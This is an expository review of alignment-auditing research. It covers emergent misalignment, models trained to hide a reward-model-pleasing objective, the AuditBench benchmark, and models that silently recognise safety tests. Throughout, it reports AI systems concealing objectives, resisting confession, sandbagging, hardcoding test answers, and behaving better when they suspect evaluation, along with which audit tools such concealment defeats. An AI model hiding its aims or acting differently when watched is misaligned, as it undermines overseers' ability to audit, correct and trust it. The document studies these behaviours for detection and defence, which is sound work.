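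Nadaf also prevented the misbehaviour by removing the persona during training. To find the persona, he had the original model read the same response twice, with instructions describing the speaker once as dangerously reckless and once as careful, and compared the activations. Because the response was identical, the difference reflected only the described speaker. Responses in four unrelated fields gave similar differences, which together define a small set of directions. Without any removal, 27.7 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. Projecting out the persona directions at every step of fine-tuning reduced this to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5 per cent.

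This would be the best evidence that the persona is necessary, except that the model also stopped giving bad advice in the field it was being trained on. Its score for following the narrow training fell from 0.90 to zero. If the model can't learn to give bad advice, the experiment can't show why bad advice spreads. Nadaf acknowledges this, and adds that the two scores are not independent because he derived both from the same alignment ratings. Giving reckless advice in one field may be part of the character he removed.

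Another objection is that there may not be a single persona. If every kind of bad training strengthened the same character, the directions extracted from different models should be similar. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that they often aren't. The directions were similar in models trained on advice, as Soligo's team had reported. But in the open model Olmo, the direction from insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04 with the direction from bad medical advice. In Qwen, rewriting the medical advice as code without changing its content lowered the similarity to 0.46.

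Removing the wrong direction could even increase misalignment. Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3 per cent. This result contradicts the claim that all emergent misalignment shares a single direction. One feature may still contribute to both directions, because contrastive vectors also pick up differences in format, which can make them point in different directions. Wang's toxic persona feature became more active in GPT-4o after training on code as well as on advice.

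Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models that had been told to be evil. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the bad training data in the original model's activation space. After fine-tuning on insecure code, prompts close to the training data got much more malicious answers than distant ones, with an average rank correlation of −0.75 between distance and malice across four models. For models told to be evil, the average correlation was −0.08. They argue that a model that had switched character altogether should be about equally malicious at every distance.

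The models vary widely around that average. For the model told to be evil, the correlation was +0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo, and in Olmo the fine-tuned version gave almost the same figure, −0.65. The comparison separates the two kinds of malice clearly in some models and not at all in others. The finding about distance is better supported, and it agrees with Betley's team's observation that the insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when a question asked for a reply in the form of Python code. Persona features could still be how the bad training generalises, but how strongly they activate depends on how closely a new question resembles the training examples.

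## Models trained to hide an objective, where the right answer is known

Researchers who study emergent misalignment know which data caused it because they chose the data. An auditor examining a commercial model before its release doesn't have this knowledge, so if she finds nothing, she can't tell whether the model is sound or she missed a flaw. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, call this the problem of validation. Anthropic addresses it with the auditing game, in which one group trains a flaw into a model and another group, not told what the flaw is, tries to find it.

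A known answer also lets researchers count false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and on two benign ones. A human auditor working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage, so a model trained to hide its objective is a harder test.

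### A made-up study and a secret aim

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic set up such a test with a variant of the chat model Claude Haiku 3.5. Reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during post-training in place of human judges, have blind spots. The researchers wanted a model that exploited these blind spots as a general policy and concealed this from users.

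Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used the same model, describe its training. In the first stage, the pretraining text included synthetic documents about a fictional research paper, supposedly from a group at the University of Oxford. The paper lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are silly, such as liking chocolate in recipes, while others could do harm, such as disliking answers that send users to a doctor. In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences without revealing why.

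The designers held back the other five habits as a test. A model that had learned only the 47 would not be expected to show these five, yet this one acted on them more and more as the second stage went on. For instance, it began to follow its poems with a verse about having written a poem, although no training example rewarded it for that. The appearance of these untrained habits is the main evidence that the model acquired an objective. Its secrecy also fits the objective, since according to one entry in the fake catalogue, reward models penalize any answer that admits to flaws in reward training.

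Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark built on the same idea. Fraser-Taliente's team points out that access to the training data was crucial to success in this early work. Anthropic adds that the interpretability tools helped auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the documents that had caused it.

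Anthropic had trained the SAE on text that included the fake documents, so it could have features for their subject matter. An auditor could pick out features active at the start of the assistant's turn, read the texts that activated them most strongly, and find the Oxford study. Used this way, an SAE is close to a search engine for the training data. When Bricken's team later replaced the human teams with automated auditors, they could win with such an SAE but failed with one whose training text lacked the fake documents.

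Marks's team also elicited the secret without examining the model's internals, by having the model write text other than the assistant's replies. When it wrote the user's next message, 1.2 per cent of samples revealed something about reward-model biases. When it continued a third-person text about an assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4 per cent did. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures and finds that both methods fail on its own version of the model, based on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. In that version's last round of training, Claude tried many ways of extracting a confession, and Llama learned to prefer replies that revealed nothing. After that, its confession rate was close to zero.

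They then examined the model with an off-the-shelf SAE that had not been trained on the fake documents. They summed each feature's activity on the assistant token over all the prompts in a training set and looked at the 20 features with the highest totals. One feature was active just where the model was indulging a supposed preference, for example by quoting a country's population in brackets, recommending a film or urging the user to vote. It was also active on the fake documents. In the original Llama, however, this feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who relied on its usual label would have learned little. The team doubts its result because it ran no game and so doesn't know whether the feature would have helped anyone who lacked the answer.

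### Where the objective is represented

Anthropic's interpretability researchers used attribution graphs to study how the objective produced particular answers in the original Claude version. They trained the transcoder, an interpretable replacement for the model's MLP blocks, on pretraining text that included the fake documents but no conversations. One of its ten million features represented the reward-model biases as the Oxford study describes them. On pretraining text, this feature activated almost only where a document mentioned the study or the biases.

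The feature was active nearly everywhere in conversations. The researchers wrote 100 short questions and statements, and when these were formatted as a user's message to an assistant, the feature was active on all of them. Without that formatting, it was active on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and poems are the subject of one of the biases. The researchers think fine-tuning had tied the idea of pleasing reward models to the assistant character, so that the model represented this idea whenever it played that character, whatever the topic.

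The graphs then showed how permanently active features lead to occasional behaviour. When the user asks for a poem, the bias features and the poetry features together activate features for adding something to a finished text. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48 to about 12 per cent. Another held-back preference was to remind people to call the emergency services when the subject is law. After a list of law schools, 42 per cent of continuations gave this reminder and 56 per cent urged the user to vote. Suppressing the bias features reduced these figures to 6 and 0 per cent.

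The mechanism was different for chocolate. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate", but the path from the bias features to that word was weak. Stronger paths ran straight to the output from ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs. Training had directly rewarded chocolate, and the model seems to have learned it partly as a habit. The objective still had some influence, since steering against the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". So even in a model trained to have a single hidden objective, that objective explains some odd behaviours much better than others.

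These researchers knew what they were looking for and had trained their tool on documents that revealed the objective. So although the graphs are strong evidence about how the objective works, they are weak evidence that anyone without that knowledge would have found it this way.

### Auditors that can play more than once

A human team can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Auditors also vary in skill, and there are too few experts for meaningful statistics. Bricken's team therefore gave the audits to an agent built on a language model, with tools for chatting with the target, searching its training data and inspecting its features. Researchers can run the agent many times from the same starting point, remove one tool, and measure how the success rate changes.

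The agent solved the hidden-objective game in 13 per cent of runs. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis, so the team ran many agents in parallel and had an outer loop combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42 per cent. Even without combining findings, ten independent runs at 13 per cent would include at least one success about three times in four, but somebody would still have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones. The team warns that the results may be unrepresentative because it developed and tested the agent on the same game.

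Fraser-Taliente's team used the game to test whether an auditor could win without the training data. This is more realistic for a flaw that arose by accident, since the data responsible may be rare or may not exist as identifiable documents. The team trained an NLA and an SAE only on generic text, at a layer just before the middle of the model, where the earlier graphs had placed a bias feature. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the original game. To win, it had to show in its report that the model knew its odd habits were documented biases of reward models.

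The auditor won between 12 and 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor provoked one of the habits, such as chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the answer, and found descriptions of the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. These descriptions appeared most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn, which agrees with the attribution graphs. The SAE revealed individual habits, for example through a feature for chocolate in recipes, but never what connected them.

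The choice of grader and rubric affects how much can be concluded from the result. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric from Bricken's study, to which the team had added a clause crediting evidence from the model's internals. Without that clause, an auditor with no access to training data could hardly win. Evidence from either the SAE or the NLA qualified, but the rubric suits a tool that writes its findings in words. The team checked the rubric by grading 22 reports by hand, then used it unchanged for all runs.

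The NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the Oxford study. It could have brought up the study from memory without reading it in the activation. However, NLAs trained at a later layer, two thirds of the way through the model, often mentioned particular habits but did not mention reward models. If the verbalizer were simply relying on memory, the layer should matter less. The clue is useful to an auditor either way, but the difference matters to anyone who takes the descriptions as a readout of what the model was computing.

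When the auditor could search only the pretraining text, it often searched for "reward model", found the fake documents almost at once, and gained nothing from the NLA. When it could also search the fine-tuning data, it did worse, because it assumed that misalignment comes from post-training and spent most of its effort there, and in this case the NLA did help.

### AuditBench and its best tools

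Testing a tool on one model with one hidden behaviour can't show whether the tool works in general. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant, PRISM-4, with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while behaving normally with everyone else. Another is to quietly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team made four versions of each behaviour, for a total of 56 models.

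The versions come from two ways of planting a behaviour and two ways of teaching concealment. Transcript distillation trains the model on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other method trains it on 40,000 synthetic documents that report fictional tests in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. To teach concealment, the team used an automated attacker to extract confessions, then had another model rewrite them so that they revealed nothing. The team trained some models only on the rewritten replies. It also trained others to avoid the original confessions, using Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), and these confessed less.

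The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It had to end each investigation with ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The team ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs.

The best tools were black-box, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. One has the model continue raw text, another has it write the user's next message, and a third, prefilling, supplies the opening words of its answer. None of them helped when the agent had to operate them itself. They helped when an auxiliary model generated many varied prompts and the agent only had to read the results. In this scaffolded form, the three tools reached 58.0, 53.2 and 51.6 per cent.

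White-box tools, which read or alter activations, helped less. They raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, and lowered it slightly on models trained with KTO. The SAE could help with particular secrets. On a model that was selectively sceptical of AI regulation, it surfaced features about AI governance and raised the auditor's successes from 1 run in 16 to 8, though scaffolded prefilling found the same behaviour in 15. No tool helped much on the models trained on transcripts and with KTO, where the average success rate was 22.2 per cent.

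Sheshadri's team found that a tool can surface the right evidence without improving the agent's results, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. The agent never used the plain text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. On a model that cheats by hardcoding the answers to test cases, the SAE showed features for programming-contest formats, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Steering towards honesty caused a different problem by making models admit to misconduct they had never learned. The agent followed these false leads, which lowered its success rate to 22.3 per cent.

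### How both results can be true

An auditor succeeds in AuditBench by identifying a model's habit, but in the hidden-objective game it must find the reason behind 47 habits. A habit, such as adding chocolate to everything, shows in the model's outputs, so a tool that collects many varied outputs should be good at finding habits. The reason behind the 47 habits need not appear in any output, particularly after training that penalised mentioning it. The NLA results fit this account well, because the NLA helped auditors find the root cause without significantly increasing the number of habits they found.

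In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a small set of extra weights, called an introspection adapter, on hundreds of models with known planted behaviours. Adding the adapter to a new model makes that model describe its own planted behaviours. They tested it on the open replication of the hidden-objective model, where 100 questions brought out 16 of the 52 supposed preferences, compared with 2 without the adapter. The model still never said that it was trying to please reward models.

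The comparison between tools is also incomplete, because nobody has yet put the best tool from each study into the same auditing game. AuditBench did not include an NLA. Its closest equivalent was the activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, which was among the better white-box tools. Fraser-Taliente's auditor could converse with the target but had no scaffolded black-box tools. On the original model, third-person completions had revealed the secret in 11.4 per cent of samples, so an auditor that could collect hundreds of them might easily beat the 3 per cent baseline.

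The ranking of tools in AuditBench is also unsettled. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an improved honesty vector, built from new contrasting texts and applied differently. On the document-trained models, auditors using it found the hidden behaviour in about 83 to 91 per cent of runs, compared with 35 to 39 per cent for the original honesty tool. The new vector performed as well as scaffolded text completion on the same models. The original tool's failure therefore came more from how it was built than from any weakness of steering, though the new result covers only the half of the benchmark that is easier to audit.

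Introspection adapters reached 59 per cent across all 56 models. Shenoy's team reports 53 per cent for the next-best tool, but AuditBench reports 58.0 per cent for scaffolded text completion, so the lead may be very small. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found that such adapters quickly memorise the models they train on. Their paper, *WaXup*, creates extra training examples by averaging the weights of two models, which produces a model with some of the behaviour of each. This raised the rate of correct self-descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points.

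### Are planted flaws too easy to read?

All these scores come from deliberately altered models, usually ones trained briefly on one kind of material. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, argue that this leaves marks that ordinary training does not. They ran 33 model organisms, including several with emergent misalignment, and the original version of each on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the planted flaw. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference in middle-layer activations between the two models across the texts, which gives a vector δ. They interpreted δ by inserting it into a prompt that makes a model repeat words, to see which words came out, and by steering the fine-tuned model with it. A model trained on risky financial advice produced words such as "stocks" and "investments".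 When a model that had learned to love cats from lists of numbers was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its answer began with a cosy cat coffee.

An agent given these readings and five questions to ask the models identified the general subject of the training for 91 per cent of the organisms. An agent that could only chat identified it for 39 per cent, even with fifty questions. The readings also worked when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with its base model, which had no chat training. The small amount of narrow training at the end was still detectable, although chat training had changed the model much more. Chat training by itself left few or no traces.

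Minder's team suspects overfitting. If every training text is about baking, the model can lower its error by representing baking all the time. To test this, they ran both models on the same text and replaced only the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ with the original model's value:

h̃ = P·h(original) + (I − P)·h(fine-tuned), with P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

P projects onto δ, so I − P removes the component along δ and leaves the rest unchanged. With that component removed, all three fine-tuned models tested predicted their own training documents worse, and two of them predicted ordinary web text better. In those two, the trace therefore helps the model predict its training documents but makes it worse at predicting ordinary text, as overfitting would.

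The objection casts doubt on any claim that a tool that finds planted flaws will also find natural ones. An unwanted behaviour that emerged over months of varied training might be spread thinly through the model, without such a marker. Sheshadri's team acknowledges this limitation of AuditBench.

### What the defenders can reply

However, designers can remove much of the trace. Minder's team mixed unrelated web text into the fine-tuning data, and one such text for every ten training documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of web text and training documents, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the subject of the training. But the models also learned the planted facts less firmly, and the smallest Llama model lost many of them. The hidden-objective model is less affected by this problem than most model organisms, because its fake documents were part of a wider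 pretraining corpus.

AuditBench varies the training partly because of this objection, and its results partly support it. The document-trained models, which resemble Minder's organisms most closely, were the easiest to audit and the only ones on which white-box tools clearly helped. The transcript-trained models, whose data were half ordinary conversation, were harder to audit. A tool's score on document-trained models is therefore a poor guide to its score on transcript-trained ones, let alone on a commercial model.

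Some planted flaws are hard to find. Shenoy and colleagues describe a game run by the UK AI Security Institute in which one team trained models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. Ten detection methods failed to identify the sandbaggers reliably. The introspection adapter did better, producing claims of sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of answers from these models, compared with 15.8 per cent from AuditBench models that do not sandbag. This is a usable warning sign, but it gives many false alarms, and the adapter did not identify how the models were underperforming. A tool that fails on planted flaws like these is unlikely to find subtler ones, so the games are better at ruling tools out than at showing that they work.

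Shenoy's team also tried to keep the shortcut out of its own training. It rewrote training answers that stated the planted rule openly, added examples in which the trigger for a behaviour was absent, and mixed in ordinary chat. It then tested whether the adapter could report a flaw that wasn't the most recent thing a model had learned. For two AuditBench behaviours, it started from the flawed model, trained further behaviours into it, and taught the adapter to report only those, so the adapter could no longer find the older flaw by looking for what had changed. Correct reports fell from 22 and 26 per cent to 8 and 10 per cent. Without an adapter, neither model had ever reported its flaw.

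## Models that recognise a test without saying so

Auditing games test whether investigators can find a flaw that a model hides. Most safety tests are simpler. Researchers give a model opportunities to do harm and count how often it does. That count predicts the model's behaviour elsewhere only if the model would act the same way outside the test. A model that behaves well only because it has recognised the test gets the same score as one that always behaves well. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

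Models sometimes write down their suspicion that they are being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes a test in which a system was about to dispense the blood thinner warfarin at ten times the normal dose. In its chain of thought, the model called this "a classic agentic safety test", considered how it should behave for the evaluation, and decided to raise the alarm without intervening.

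Counting how often a model says it may be in a test gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises one, because it can do so without writing anything about it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked the models after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests at a rate of 12.5 per cent and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 45.5 per cent. But the rate at which they raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent, so anyone who read only the transcripts would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

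### Suppressing the idea of a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) on 100 synthetic honeypots, invented scenarios in which a model could benefit from doing something wrong, such as deleting evidence against it. The model wrote that it was being tested more than 80 per cent of the time, and it misbehaved in none of the scenarios. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that also tested the model, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained its low rates of deception.

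Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers looked for the cause inside the model. They compared an early training snapshot with the final model and found four SAE features that had become more active on tests of misalignment. The features were labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety".

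The researchers also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 4. A model picks each token according to scores called logits, and the team sampled from

logits(Sonnet 4.5) + α · [logits(Sonnet 4.5) − logits(Sonnet 4)]

If Sonnet 4 gives a word a score of 1 and Sonnet 4.5 gives it 2, then α = 1 raises the score to 3. The amplified model called the honeypots tests more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and often earlier in its answer. In one scenario, it called the honeypot a test when Sonnet 4.5 had not. The suspicion was therefore probably present in Sonnet 4.5's output scores before it was strong enough to appear in the text.

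To test whether this recognition affected behaviour, the researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent it. Ten were SAE features, including the four that had risen and others for subjects such as fantasy, simulated worlds and tests from God. The other four were contrastive vectors, each made from a single pair of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described the assistant as "an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and the second described it as an AI having a conversation with a user. The researchers steered the model away from one vector at a time, at every token. They tuned the strength by hand to get the largest effect without garbling the output, and excluded garbled transcripts.

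Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests much less often. Suppressing some of them also raised the rate of misaligned actions on the honeypots, to a maximum of 8 to 9 per cent, though for most vectors the rate stayed between 0 and 5 per cent. One percentage point is one prompt, so the smallest increases mean little by themselves. The larger ones are harder to attribute to chance or general disruption, because none of ten random SAE features, applied at the same strength, produced any misaligned actions. Without steering, Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11 per cent of the same prompts.

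In one honeypot, the model has been sharing a company's proprietary techniques with students and has a chance to delete the evidence before a compliance scan. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete it and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the vector for testing as opposed to conversation, the model completed its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This suggests that it had recognised the test without saying so, and that this contributed to its refusal. But the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should, which is unusual when Claude misbehaves in such scenarios without steering. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may simply have degraded the model's reasoning or pushed it to take every available action.

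The effect of suppressing evaluation awareness varied between tests. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test every time and never misbehaved. Suppression raised its misbehaviour rate to a few per cent, compared with over 40 per cent for Sonnet 4. On Anthropic's financial crimes evaluation, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test only 10 per cent of the time, and suppression produced no misbehaviour. The earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression, and on the honeypots some vectors made it behave worse than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that only part of the improvement during training came from evaluation awareness.

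The team tested whether the four features that had risen in training also mattered without steering. They ran the earlier snapshot ten times on each honeypot and checked whether the features predicted the model's behaviour. In runs where the model never mentioned a test, the features distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance.

### Reading suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6

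Suppression reveals little about how often a model silently recognises a test. To measure that, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA, which describes activations in words. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer. Its reasoning did not mention any suspicion that it was being tested, but the NLA's description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

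To calculate a rate from such readings, the team picked 50 tokens at random from the model's responses in each transcript and ran the NLA on each. They then had a grader model flag descriptions that referred to a test, but not those that merely mentioned a subject or format. On coding problems, "consistent with swebench task format" qualified, but a remark about analysing Django code did not. The team counted a transcript as showing test awareness if the grader flagged any of its 50 descriptions. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent.

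Anthropic reports that, by this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, although it never said so. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, and under 1 per cent in ordinary use of claude.ai among users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their conversations. Measured awareness exceeded 5 per cent on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. The grader also flagged two of 50 transcripts from real work in the coding tool Claude Code, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

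The low rate in ordinary use is a better guide to the grader's reliability than the 97 per cent. If the grader wrongly flagged 3 per cent of descriptions at random, it would flag about 78 per cent of 50-token transcripts. To keep false alarms below 1 per cent of transcripts, it must wrongly flag fewer than about one in 5,000 descriptions on ordinary text.

Under this rule, if mentions of a test were spread evenly over all tokens, six in every thousand descriptions would be enough to produce a rate of 26 per cent, so that rate doesn't mean the model suspects a test a quarter of the time. The rule can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, the NLA found less awareness than the model openly expressed. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long, and even descriptions of tokens right next to an explicit remark did not mention a test.

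### Three substitutes for the truth

Nobody can compare these readings with what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente's team changed things that should make a model more or less likely to believe it is being tested, and checked whether the readings moved in the same direction.

They first compared evaluations with real use, as above. They also steered Opus 4.6 along contrastive vectors for being in a test. At a strength of 0.1, steering towards the vectors raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it, including on knowledge tests where the model never mentioned being tested. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the user prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who wanted to identify a compound they had just analysed in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed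 the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

Of the three tests, steering is the least informative. The researchers added vectors representing the idea of a test at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so an accurate NLA should mention tests whether or not the model's beliefs have changed. Evaluations differ from real conversations in subject and format as well as purpose, so that comparison alone can't show what the NLA is responding to. The realism edits are the best controlled, since they keep the task and change its presentation. Even so, a model may recognise a famous question format without concluding that it is being tested now.

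Fraser-Taliente's team claims only that the measure moves in the right direction, and recommends using it to compare evaluations or conditions. Asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test would take fewer resources, but the question lets the model connect clues it had not connected while working, and the method relies on an honest answer.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the problem of disagreeing measures

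For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic applied the method to its automated behavioural audits, in which one model tests another in invented scenarios. The researchers discarded transcripts that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. They then ran the NLA's verbalizer on the colon that opens each of the model's turns, where it often stores information about its upcoming response. They found signs of evaluation awareness, mostly unspoken, in 7.6 per cent of turns. Another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous, and 83.0 per cent showed no signs.

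Rates were especially high when the scenario threatened the model with shutdown, gave it great autonomy in a high-stakes situation, or let it come across evidence of wrongdoing. In 465 transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic, only seven of about 2,700 turns, roughly 0.3 per cent, showed awareness of being tested. But those transcripts are mostly low-stakes, and the company notes that false signs of awareness might be more common in real situations as dramatic as its audits.

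The silent recognition also appeared in sympathetic scenarios. In one, a simulated credit union customer asked to add a beneficiary to their accounts and hinted at suicidal intent. The model gently offered crisis lines and reasoned throughout about a person in distress. However, one verbalizer reading described an assistant "being systematically evaluated against a rubric", and another suggested a safety test.

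Anthropic's team also built a probe, a contrastive vector computed from prompts with and without a statement that the situation is a test. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. The team therefore gave most weight to transcripts that both methods flagged, but the disagreement between the methods remained a problem.

Anthropic used three measures of test awareness on Mythos 5's audit transcripts. It applied an NLA and a composite of three probes to the same 300 tokens from each transcript, and it asked the model in a follow-up question how likely the transcript was to be synthetic. Each measure could distinguish audits from real work and was higher for scenarios that another model found more suspicious. But the measures correlated only weakly with one another. In audits that started from real Claude Code sessions, the probes detected no more awareness than in genuine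 sessions, while the NLA and the follow-up question detected much more. Anthropic can't say whether the measures capture different kinds of awareness or whether some of them are poor.

The link with suspicious scenarios suggests a limit on how realistic a test can be. Buying weapons-grade nuclear material through a procurement assistant looks like a test however well the designers write it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a study of open models, similarly found that awareness depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the surroundings were. Anthropic suggests that this might not matter if equally extreme real situations also seemed like tests to the model, because the tests would then resemble reality, but it has no transcripts from high-stakes deployments to check this.

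There is no clear trend in how often models openly express awareness of being tested. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, also from June 2026, reports significantly more of these expressions than in earlier models, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. In Mythos 5.1, which followed in September, the rate was in line with previous models.

### An open model with a known answer

To supply the missing ground truth, Donnelly's team built a model organism that signals when it recognises a test. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about X100, a fictional family of models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. The trained model learned the habit but also reasoned about it at length. Further training on edited transcripts removed most of that reasoning and kept the sign. The researchers could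 then check any tool's reading against the sign for each prompt.

The sign responded strongly to what the system prompt said. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained it.

| Prompts | Told only that it is an X100 model | Also told it is under evaluation | Also told it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 |
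| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 |

Without such a statement, the model mostly recognised exam questions. The sign tended to appear on prompts where the original Qwen had remarked that it was answering a test question, but not on those where it had suspected a safety test. The sign almost never appeared on agentic tests, such as the blackmail scenarios, even when the prompt announced an evaluation. The organism is therefore a good stand-in for a model that recognises exam questions, but a poor one for a model that recognises honeypots.

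None of the tools Donnelly's team tried could reliably predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. The team tested ten probes, activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) and the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words an activation is pushing the model towards. They scored each tool by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen answer with the sign scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. The best versions of the probes, oracles and lens reached median AUCs of 0.66, 0.63 and 0.72 respectively across four datasets. These figures are generous because the team picked the best versions after seeing the results. Four vectors from contrasting prompts, including one from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, scored between 0.45 and 0.56. The team did not test an NLA.

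Yet one of those failed vectors worked well for steering. Pushing the model along it towards "evaluation" raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5.0 to 40.8 per cent, and pushing towards "deployment" lowered it to 0.2. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found the same mismatch in unaltered models. They built a vector for each of six open models from 16 pairs of prompts, half announcing a real user and half an AI evaluator. In every model, the vector at its best layer separated real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7. But it barely predicted which answers would mention a test, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.19, about what random directions gave. A strong correlation would have been hard to find, since at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers did not mention a test. Even so, steering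 four of the models along their vectors made them mention tests more often.

Heidari's team also followed the open model Olmo 3 through its training. Before any assistant training, the base model already represented the difference between tests and conversations. Fine-tuning on example conversations sharpened this representation, and later stages barely changed its direction. A model may therefore be able to recognise tests from descriptions of them in its pretraining text, without being trained on the tests themselves.

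### What suppression shows

These results matter for interpreting the suppression experiments, which are the main evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour. A vector can change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't use that vector to recognise a test.

Anthropic suppressed three contrastive vectors in an early version of Mythos Preview. The vectors came from sets of prompts that differed, respectively, in whether an agent recognises a test, whether the prompt indicates monitoring, and whether an agent behaves differently when nobody is watching. The researchers applied each vector at a strength of 0.1 across all layers, roughly the highest strength possible before the model's output deteriorated. As controls, they used vectors from pairs such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

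Suppressing any of the three reduced mentions of tests and moderately raised misaligned behaviour, though its rate stayed below those of unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Cooperation with human misuse rose most, followed by cooperation with harmful system prompts. Deception scores rose only slightly, with no transcript above 4 out of 10. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The increases in Sonnet 4.5's multi-turn audits likewise came from passive compliance with harmful instructions, not from goals the model pursued on its own.

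A model that no longer suspects a trap may take a harmful request at face value and grant it. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn sees the Sonnet 4.5 result as what one would expect after removing a feature on which behaviour causally depends. Alternatively, the vector may have made the model more agreeable. Outside researchers found that the vector contrasting testing with conversation, which Anthropic used for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, may also make a model friendlier and more conversational, and Anthropic's experiments supported this. A friendlier model would probably cooperate more with misuse whether or not it suspected a test. Random vectors don't control for this because they don't encode friendliness. A vector for friendliness alone would be a better control.

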